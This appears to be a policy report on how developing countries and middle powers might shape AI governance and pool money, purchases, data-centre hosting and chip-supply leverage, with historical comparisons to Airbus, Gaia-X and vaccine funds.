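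Cai and Guan's categories fit some countries badly. They put Uruguay in the group with weak capability, yet it ranks 55th on the index of government AI readiness they use, ahead of South Africa and Mexico, which they place among the rule-shapers. They class Kenya and Nigeria as wary of expensive compliance, but both have drafted demanding AI bills. Costa Rica, which they class as a taker of other people's rules, made one of the more practical proposals in Geneva. Cai and Guan say that a country can belong to different types on different subjects. Their account of China's initiatives is noticeably favorable, but the case that southern countries don't share a single interest doesn't depend on it.

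### What the South Centre and the regional bodies want

In Geneva the South Centre tried to state a common position. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) has seven requests:

1. Treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control its use and share the benefits.
2. Expand financing for AI infrastructure, including through a global fund.
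3. Strengthen partnerships that build skills and institutions.
4. Make the transfer of knowledge and technology mandatory.
5. Promote open-source AI that countries can adapt to their own languages.
6. Make national rules work together without making them identical.
7. Let developing countries take a real part in setting standards and methods of evaluation.

Infrastructure finance and mandatory technology transfer would take money or technology from richer states and companies, which have shown little willingness to give up either. Better coordination among the countries asking for them may improve those countries' bargaining position, but it won't remove the conflict of interest. Compatible rules and participation in standard-setting are much easier to grant.

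Control over data could also divide the countries making the request. A state with a large population can charge for its data, but a state whose language has little text online may gain more by giving its data away, so that models learn the language at all.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 ties AI to the Union's long-term development plan and emphasises education, health and agriculture. ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary, and each member can adapt it. ASEAN's approach would be hard to combine with mandatory technology transfer, and Singapore, an ASEAN member far richer than its neighbours, might be one of the countries that have to pay.

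Regions can produce many documents on AI as readily as the UN can. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists five African strategies, white papers and declarations on AI from June 2023 to May 2025, and notes that the list is incomplete.

### Small groups and broad forums

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues for small groups. One objector can hold up a decision that needs the agreement of nearly 200 states, but a few willing governments can agree on, for example, a way to detect deepfakes and let others adopt it later. The ten-member network of AI safety institutes is evidence for this view, since it ran joint tests within weeks of its founding.

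The UN AI Advisory Body argues that exclusive groups undermine some of their own goals. A prohibition works only if the countries where people might evade it have accepted it, and a small group may never hear about problems that are common elsewhere. The advisory body found that training data, access to computing power and discrimination against marginalised groups got relatively little attention in the major initiatives.

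The speed of international rule-making may depend more on how much an agreement requires than on how many states discuss it. World leaders agreed on the UN panel in principle in September 2024, and it presented a preliminary report in July 2026. Over almost the same period, the Council of Europe treaty received one of the five ratifications it needs. The panel moved quickly because it imposes no duties on anyone, while the treaty will bind its parties.

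The panel also shows how a broad forum can end up adopting only the little that all its members will accept. Oweke reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer states fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods largely open.

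But this comes from seeking consensus, not just from having many members. The Assembly voted through the panel's members despite American opposition. A majority can get a scientific report written that way, but it can't make the United States regulate its AI companies. Neither could a small group that the United States had declined to join.

Whether a small group or a broad one is better depends on the task. A few capable institutes can test models for weapons knowledge on everyone's behalf, but rules for screening synthetic DNA need nearly every country with suppliers to take part. A common form for reporting AI incidents falls between the two, since a dozen states could start using it.

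Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva, which called for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, fits that middle ground. Chatham House interprets the phrase as shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These tasks involve agreeing on common standards, which need little enforcement. Chatham House wants small coalitions to do this work and the UN to link them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) also proposes one UN-based roadmap. Either plan could add to the number of forums unless governments close or merge some existing ones.

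The states that start such a scheme should also set a date to revise it with those that join later. Otherwise latecomers will have to accept a text written without them or go without one, as Ghana must with the Council of Europe treaty.

### Sharing delegates and paying for them

Regional blocs are the most obvious way for small states to be heard. They already have secretariats, and a position that all of ASEAN supports is harder to ignore than one from Laos. But a bloc's members have to agree among themselves first. ASEAN includes Singapore, seventh in the world on the readiness index, and Cambodia, 118th, so a position that suits both may have little substance. Cai and Guan add that the countries most in need of collective action are the least able to pay for it.

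In a narrower arrangement, several states share technical experts. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to follow one standards committee properly, and the influence gained is worth $50,000 to each of eight states. None would pay for an expert alone. If all eight share one, each pays $25,000 and comes out $25,000 ahead. A state that doesn't pay would still benefit from a better standard, so free-riding is a risk. Funding the expert from a regional body's regular budget reduces that risk, because a member would find it harder to withhold its share of one budget item than to skip a separate collection.

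States that share an expert have to agree on how to instruct them, which is easier for eight countries that share a language or export industry than for a whole continent. Where each national member has its own vote, every government also needs someone at home who can read the expert's advice and cast it. Oweke's job shows that one negotiator can speak for 134 countries on a well-defined question, though this doesn't guarantee that the countries get what they want.

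Paying for participation directly would cost much less than the larger plans for AI development. Assuming each official costs $150,000 a year, including travel, two more for each of the 118 countries would cost about $35 million a year. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated in 2024 that building AI capacity in countries that lack it would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, and in February 2026 the Secretary-General called for a $3 billion fund.

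Voluntary funds have a poor record of attracting money from business. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development projects, received $83,155 from private donors between 2017 and mid-2024. Donors may also prefer to pay for attendance at the forums they favour. A fund for participation should therefore let the receiving governments choose which meetings to attend, and pay for the same people to attend over several years.

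Cai and Guan would spend the money on technical ability before committee seats, because a delegate whose government can't evaluate a model or check a contract has little to contribute. They are right that attendance alone achieves little, as Geneva showed. But some skills come from taking part, and by the time a government has built a testing laboratory, others may have finished writing the standard. An engineer who sat on a committee and also advised the ministry on what it buys would serve both purposes, and all but the smallest states could arrange this.

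## Plans for states to pool money, purchases and supply-chain power

A seat on a standards committee gives a country some say over rules, but not a model, computing power or the means to bargain for either. Several writers have proposed that states without a frontier developer pool their resources to get these. These states could build a frontier model together, buy AI from one another, host data centres for American companies in return for access, or threaten to withhold the machines and materials that chip-makers need.

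### A frontier model owned by allies

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out the most expensive plan, which Leicht estimates would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He wrote it within days of the June suspension of Anthropic's models. He assumes that the best model gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies can't rely on the US government to share it. If both are true, a country either owns a frontier model or depends on the goodwill of whoever does. Leicht thinks no ally could pay for one or withstand American pressure alone, so several would have to build it together.

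| Item | Leicht's estimate (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power to use until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Coding agents from foreign developers | 3 |
| Sum of the items | 486–511 |

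Leicht says that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, and that only their order of magnitude is reasonably reliable. Some of the smaller items aren't quite consistent. For example, he allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but paying them the $5–8 million a year he proposes would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Correcting this would barely change the total, but a rise in chip prices would change it a great deal, since chips and buildings make up more than half of it.

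The money would go to a company organised like an American AI lab. Each government would appoint a senior envoy to pass on its demands, so that ministers could influence the project without running the research. Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join while they still hope for good terms from Washington. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already proposed a multinational partnership, arguing that mid-sized economies can't catch up on their own.

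Funding such a model is closer to an assurance problem than a free-rider problem, because the owners can deny access to states that haven't paid. The bigger problem is that the United States could buy off members. To counter this, Leicht proposes collecting all the money at the start, with no refunds.

Suppose five members each put in $100 billion, and the project has a 60 percent chance of producing a model worth $200 billion to each of them. Each member's expected return is $120 billion, so joining gains it $20 billion on average. Suppose also that the United States offers any one of them data centres and guaranteed access, together worth $60 billion, if it stays out or leaves. If members pay in four equal yearly instalments, a member that has paid only the first still owes $75 billion, so it expects to gain $45 billion by staying and takes the American offer instead. If it has already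 paid in full, staying is worth $120 billion and it refuses the offer.

But Washington can make the same offer before anyone signs, when joining is worth only 20. Payment in advance keeps members from leaving, but it doesn't give states a reason to join. Leicht himself asks whether Britain would ever sign up.

The United States could also refuse to sell the chips, restrict the coding agents that now do much of a lab's work, or retaliate on tariffs and intelligence-sharing. Leicht hopes Washington would expect the project to fail and so not try to stop it until too late, which is a risky assumption for a $500 billion project. Chinese companies could unintentionally hurt the project by giving away models almost as good as the one the project is meant to sell.

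In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion to the plan's cost, because chips would be scarcer and the American labs further ahead. He doesn't expect governments to carry it out. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to the essay, guywj praises its honesty about the cost but warns that the essay could become an argument for doing nothing.

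### Buying from one another

Brookings proposes a more modest approach it calls modular sovereignty. States would keep control of the parts of the AI supply chain that matter most to them and accept dependence elsewhere. They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would control its own applications and how it used them.

The plan concentrates on AI for machinery and industry, where American companies are less entrenched than in chatbots, though Chinese companies are strong. China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so Brookings thinks competing on price would fail. It recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where a buyer may reject a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

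Each government would commit a fixed share of its purchases in chosen categories, over a fixed period, and open those tenders to the other governments' suppliers. A company with signed contracts can borrow against them and invest before it has a large market. Its early customers also supply the data from real factories and hospitals that it needs to improve its product.

Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion a year, but most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so far less could be spent on AI. Purchasing also wouldn't cover the plan's full cost, which Brookings puts at several hundred billion dollars over several years. Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. It suggests joint European borrowing, which would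 face legal challenges and need agreement that the member states have not reached.

As in other industries, if every government buys from its own national champion, no supplier grows large enough to compete with American or Chinese companies. If only one government opens its tenders to foreign suppliers, its companies lose orders at home and gain none abroad. Even if governments agree to open their tenders together, each has a reason to keep quietly buying at home while its companies sell abroad.

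This kind of cheating is easier to punish than most because the other members can exclude the offender's companies from their tenders and buy from rival suppliers, with little harm to themselves. Brookings would also make access to shared computing power and models depend on continued contributions, and would require a supermajority for large spending decisions so that no single member could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies on their own projects.

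A purchasing coalition would need Europe, Japan and South Korea to make its market large enough. Brookings expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip exports or using its security relationships to discourage members. World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers but allow exceptions for security. Chinese suppliers would lose contracts too, and Beijing has trade measures it could use in response. The coalition's best defence is to exclude suppliers for stated security reasons that any company can check, rather than for their nationality.

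### Data centres in return for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, advises middle powers not to build a frontier model because they are unlikely to catch up. It recommends that they instead host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to those companies' best models. It gives this advice partly because it expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, and thinks the United States could eventually produce 99 percent of the world's output.

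A host country could want the deal without sharing that forecast. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht described the terms he thinks a developer would accept. The host would offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years (a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months), and the developer would promise to sell there whatever it sells in the United States. The figures in *The Moonshot* imply a cost of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, but Leicht thinks the host could get American companies to pay it. The host would mainly contribute land, electricity and quick permits.

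He prefers a contract with the company to one with the US government, and cites Britain's experience. In December 2025 the United States brought food standards into negotiations over its technology deal with Britain, and OpenAI later backed out of a planned data centre, blaming energy prices and copyright rules. A company with a site in a country would also have a reason to lobby for that country.

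Such a contract would have helped little when Fable 5 went offline, because Americans had lost access too. Leicht concedes this, and says the guarantee is meant for cases where Americans can buy a model and others can't. Something like that happened with Mythos 5 two weeks later, when selected American organisations got it back before foreign ones. For restricted models like Mythos 5, he thinks hosts would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

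Existing deals fall short of his terms. The United Arab Emirates had trouble getting permission to import the chips at all, so it could ask for little else. A Norwegian project that began with OpenAI is now mainly a Microsoft project.

One country can sign such a deal alone, but competing hosts may give up the guarantee to attract a company. Suppose a foreign site is worth $3 billion more to a company than its best American site, and an access guarantee would cost it $1 billion. If every possible host insists on the guarantee, the company will agree because it still gains $2 billion by building abroad. But if one host drops the demand to win the site, the others have to do the same or lose the site, and soon no host has a guarantee. The hosts could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of minimum terms, as long as those terms didn't cost the company more than it gained by building abroad.

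Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the whole approach. She objects to giving the largest American technology companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to build in Europe, and argues that tying European industry to American labs would deepen its dependence. Her criticism is strongest where the host makes concessions up front in return for a promise that a foreign government can override, and weaker where the company would have built the data centre anyway and the host gives up nothing for the access clause.

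Forethought suggests that hosts also build a relationship with China so that they have an alternative. But a country that does this to get better terms might lose the access it is bargaining for. The 80,000 Hours interviewer cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having Chinese ties.

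### Chip-making as a threat

Forethought proposes that allies threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the United States still refuses access. Later, the allies would demand the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. The allies would also press for superintelligence trained to refuse any order to attack them. Forethought admits that outsiders would find such training very hard to verify and that Americans might think the idea insane.

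Leicht wants to use the same supplies more defensively. The members of his joint project would restrict exports to the United States only if it stopped selling them chips. Nvidia designs those chips and needs the allies' equipment to have them made, so he expects it to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. Brookings would make no threats, because it thinks they would provoke the confrontation its plan is supposed to prevent.

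The best evidence on whether such threats work comes from the Netherlands. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan studied how the United States got the Dutch government to restrict sales of one class of ASML machine to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials.

The Netherlands gave way step by step to US pressure to restrict chipmaking exports, even though ASML seems to give it the strongest position a middle power could hold. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and a single light source in one of them contains more than 450,000 parts. In January 2023 the Dutch agreed to restrict sales of the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines, and they issued the rules in June. That October the United States claimed authority over some less advanced Dutch machines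 as well, and in September 2024 the Netherlands adopted matching rules. China's share of ASML's sales still doubled to 29 percent in 2023, because Dutch licences let the company keep shipping for several months. The Dutch government revoked some of those licences in January 2024, after American complaints.

American officials held back for a while. Those interviewed most often said they had wanted to keep good relations with allies, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML also depends on the United States, where a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines. Stopping deliveries would have hurt the Netherlands at least as badly as the United States.

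Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the stronger country can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped, and couldn't force the middle power to back down by escalating elsewhere. The Dutch case is a limited test of this because the United States was asking the Netherlands to stop selling to somebody else, and nobody was threatening to cut off American chip-makers. It also happened under a president who valued alliances, so it can't show how a different president would react to a threat from several countries at once.

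A coalition would be harder to replace than one company. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as controlling key steps in the supply chain, and argues that American controls on China depend on their cooperation. But Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, which makes it very hard for them to resist American pressure on other issues.

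How much a member gains by breaking a joint embargo depends on the product. Withholding the most advanced lithography machines requires only the Dutch government's agreement, because no company outside the Netherlands sells them. Fast memory comes from South Korean companies but also from the American company Micron, so no foreign embargo could cut off the supply completely. In a shortage, any supplier that kept selling could charge more, and the US government would have a strong reason to reward it.

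### Using trade to prevent superintelligence

The safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture want middle powers to use trade to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty for this purpose. A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and that none can stop it alone. On its own, a middle power can only side with a superpower and hope that the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's independence.

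Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly increase the penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. A country could avoid these measures by joining an inspection scheme. The proposal suggests using the scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which assumes that the United States and China would lead it.

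The treaty would take effect once its members made up at least 20 percent of the world's economy and 20 percent of its people. This minimum-participation clause would keep the first signatories from facing American anger alone. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the treaty would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population requirement.

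Once the treaty was in force, countries would start to free-ride. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the proposal assumes, preventing it protects every country, including those that kept trading with the United States. The trade restrictions are meant to make staying outside expensive, and they might if the coalition grew large. But a coalition with 20 percent of the world economy would cut itself off from a much larger market than it could deny to others.

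Leicht objects that the strategy gives members no way to back out, and that any country that deserts it stands to gain a great deal. The United States could offer one member at a time better trade terms, military protection or access to its models. The plan's designers accept that their first version didn't deal with this, and have suggested heavy penalties for leaving. These might keep in members that already believed in the danger, but would also discourage doubtful countries from joining.

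The proposal acknowledges that it could fail if leaders in Washington or Beijing come to think that superintelligence is close and will decide who dominates the world. They may then accept almost any economic loss to get it first. The coalition would have to give up or move towards force, and the risk of war with a nuclear power would be a strong reason for most governments never to sign.

### Four possible futures

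Which of these plans makes sense depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, describe four possible futures, which differ in how fast the frontier advances and how much better the best systems are than open-weight or other cheap ones.

In the "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast, the gap is large, and the United States would ration its best systems. The names of the other three scenarios suggest that "Tiered Access" combines slower progress with a large gap, "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" combines slower progress with a small gap.

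Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. Cost and timing give a rough way to judge the other plans.

| | Joint frontier model | Joint purchasing | Hosting for access | Chip supplies as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, small gap | Wasteful | Useful | Seldom needed | Seldom needed |
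| Fast progress, small gap | Wasteful | Useful if tenders are quick | Helps with computing power | Some value |
| Slow progress, large gap | Best chance of success | Useful | Valuable | Valuable |
| Fast progress, large gap | Most needed, least likely to work | Too slow alone | Very valuable | Very valuable, and most dangerous to use |

Leicht justifies his plan by the bottom row, where the United States holds back its best systems and those systems matter enormously. But a project that takes two years to reach the frontier is most likely to succeed when the frontier moves slowly. In Chokepoint World, it would be trying to catch up with labs whose own AI was speeding up their research, and its cost would rise every few months.

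The treaty against superintelligence is also a plan for the bottom row. Countries are meant to sign it well before then, while economic pressure could still work, but most governments would see little reason to sign that early.

When the gap is small, good models are available to everyone, and countries gain most by using them well. Leicht and Ball's advice to adopt AI quickly fits this future best, and following it takes little cooperation between states. Joint purchasing would still help industrial suppliers find customers.

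No government knows which future it will face, and the world may move from one to another. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend keeping options open and hedging against the worst outcomes. They also warn that countries that wait for certainty may be too late. Their example of early action is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. On that advice, a half-funded frontier project would be a bad early step, while access clauses in data-centre contracts look like a good one because they cost little and a government can drop them later.

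### What held earlier partnerships together

Supporters of joint projects usually point to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. France and West Germany agreed to build its first airliner in May 1969, weeks after the British government pulled out over doubts about cost and sales. A British manufacturer kept making the wings at its own risk. In 1979, with the aircraft selling, Britain's state-owned aircraft company joined the partnership with a 20 percent share. Leicht expects some countries to treat an AI project the same way, letting others take the early risk and joining when it looks safe, and he would charge latecomers more.

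Members stayed in Airbus because each had factories and jobs that depended on it. The partnership also had a product, a company responsible for delivering it and a launch customer in Air France, then state-owned. But Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft in a year than its American rival Boeing until 2003, more than three decades after it began, whereas Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch. Washington also eventually challenged Airbus's subsidies, and after a long dispute the World Trade Organization allowed it in 2019 to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

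Gaia-X, a European plan for linked cloud services, went badly. Twenty-two French and German companies and organisations founded its association in 2020, and it later grew to several hundred members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Brookings blames scattered responsibility, little capital and the lack of any product that a single party had to deliver. After years of work on standards, Europe still had no competitor to the American cloud companies. Members had little to lose by leaving, and the French cloud company Scaleway, one of the founders, left in 2021.

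The comparison suggests that plans work better when members would lose something by leaving. A budget and a product don't guarantee success, since governments have backed many projects that had both and still failed.

Joint purchasing has a better record in public health. The Pan American Health Organization has run a revolving fund for vaccines since the late 1970s, and more than 40 countries and territories buy through it. The fund combines their orders, negotiates with manufacturers and charges every member the same price. Countries pay from their own budgets but get 60 days' credit, so a ministry short of cash doesn't miss a delivery. Members have stayed because they need vaccines every year and only members get the fund's prices and credit.

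COVAX, the scheme set up in 2020 to buy Covid vaccines for the whole world, faced a shortage of doses. It aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries joined it but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead in the queue. Then India, home of COVAX's largest early supplier, held back exports during its own epidemic in 2021. The scheme had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, many of them long after the recipient countries needed them most.

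COVAX members had the same reason to make separate deals as states bidding for a few places in a restricted AI programme. The scheme could not stop them or make the Indian government allow exports. When buying ordinary models, which a developer can sell widely, an AI buying group would probably work more like the vaccine fund, but when buying the newest ones it would probably work more like COVAX. The group would do better to sign its contracts before a shortage and to have the supplier's government sign them too.

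### What governments had done by late 2026

The EU had gone furthest in paying for shared computing power. In February 2025 it announced a programme to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres called AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU and half from national governments, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings regards this as a retreat from the original public commitment. The first sites should open around mid-2028.

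At the prices Leicht uses, the full €30 billion would buy roughly 0.7 gigawatts of capacity, about an eighth of what he thinks a frontier project needs. The gigafactories could still be useful for research, specialised models and running open-weight models. Brookings criticises member states for competing over where the sites should go and whose companies should benefit. Such competition can split a shared programme into several national ones.

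In June 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would have public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. It was still a proposal in September, and Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchasing decisions. The draft also contains no promise to buy a set amount or to open tenders to Japanese and Korean companies.

Japan and South Korea have strong national projects, but little connects them. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in the Noetra project, which plans its first major model for around fiscal year 2028. South Korea is paying several groups of companies to compete, and Epoch AI added four new Korean models to its list of notable models in the first half of 2026. Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies start with one joint project built on Noetra's work and commit to buying the results. The two countries would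 first have to settle disagreements about trust and sharing technology.

Canada and the EU agreed to cooperate more closely on AI at their summit in June 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding that December. Such memoranda aren't binding. They may help researchers work together, but a member that lost interest would give up very little, which was also a problem with Gaia-X.

These steps fit Liu's argument for small groups of trusted countries that build on complementary strengths, but they are much less than any of the plans call for. Governments had spent mostly on their own projects, and the largest common programme was inside the EU, which already had shared institutions and a shared budget.

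### Whether open models make pooling unnecessary

The availability of open-weight models is the strongest objection to this spending. A coalition could download a model only a few months behind the best instead of paying $125 billion a year for its own frontier model. Brookings accepts much of this objection. It says cheap Chinese models weaken the case for building another general-purpose model, and it favors adapting existing models wherever that is safe.

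It replies that a downloaded model is only one part of a working system. A hospital or a power grid also needs tests, maintenance, data about its own operations and someone accountable when the system fails. Open models don't supply these, or the chips they run on. The need for chips is a better reason for pooling than the wish for a European or Japanese model.

In a more sweeping reply, Leicht argues that a large joint project to build a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier at lower cost, would be a waste of money. If the United States keeps selling its best models, allies should buy those instead. If it stops, the follower will fall behind because it can no longer study or copy them.

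This leaves out the cases between those two extremes. A good open model could have served most users during a short cut-off like the one in June, and a fallback can help a state negotiate better terms even while it has access. Leicht grants that followers slightly reduce American developers' leverage and are useful for tasks that don't need frontier models, and he would encourage private followers.

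The disagreement is partly about how AI will be used. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that national plans may depend on separating the tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier AI. Few governments will find that most of their tasks need frontier AI. A coalition could therefore start with what every member needs regardless of model, such as reserve chips, secure data centres and shared tests, and postpone the decision about a frontier model. Postponing it is risky because Leicht may be right about the price.

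### States with little to contribute

Most of these plans distribute benefits according to what members contribute. Leicht would sell outsiders guaranteed access, one level below that of full members and without a vote. Brookings would give shares in computing power and technology to countries that provide money, data, energy or orders. A state with cheap hydroelectricity or useful farming data could qualify on those terms, but Malawi couldn't afford to buy access and has only a small market to offer.

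Hosting data centres is no easier, because a country with frequent power cuts can't promise a gigawatt of power in two years. Leicht and Ball similarly note that middle powers, unlike the least developed countries, have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. Almost no country can gain leverage from its place in the chip supply chain.

Poor countries would matter more in the treaty against superintelligence because it has a population threshold. Nigeria or Ethiopia would bring the coalition closer to that threshold than Canada or Australia would. Poor countries could ask for something in return for joining, such as money to replace lost trade. They would also be more exposed than richer members if Washington or Beijing cut off aid or investment in response.

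The most promising model for small countries is the vaccine fund, which buys for a group of countries at one price and offers them credit. Small countries gain more from the group price than large ones do, and the credit helps governments that receive their revenue late in the year. A similar fund could buy ordinary AI services, along with support in local languages and contract terms that a single ministry couldn't get. It would need a few larger members to make its orders big enough to interest suppliers, but those members would gain less. Regional development banks could offset this by providing the credit.

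Richer coalitions could also give away things that are easy to share. If Europe and Japan paid for safety tests or a small medical model, they could publish the test results or the model for Malawi to use. Computing time is harder to give away because countries can't use the same hour twice. COVAX's poorest members waited longest when vaccine supplies ran short, so a promise of spare computing capacity would be worth little to them. A fixed share, written into the agreement before the data centres open, would be harder for the owners to take back.
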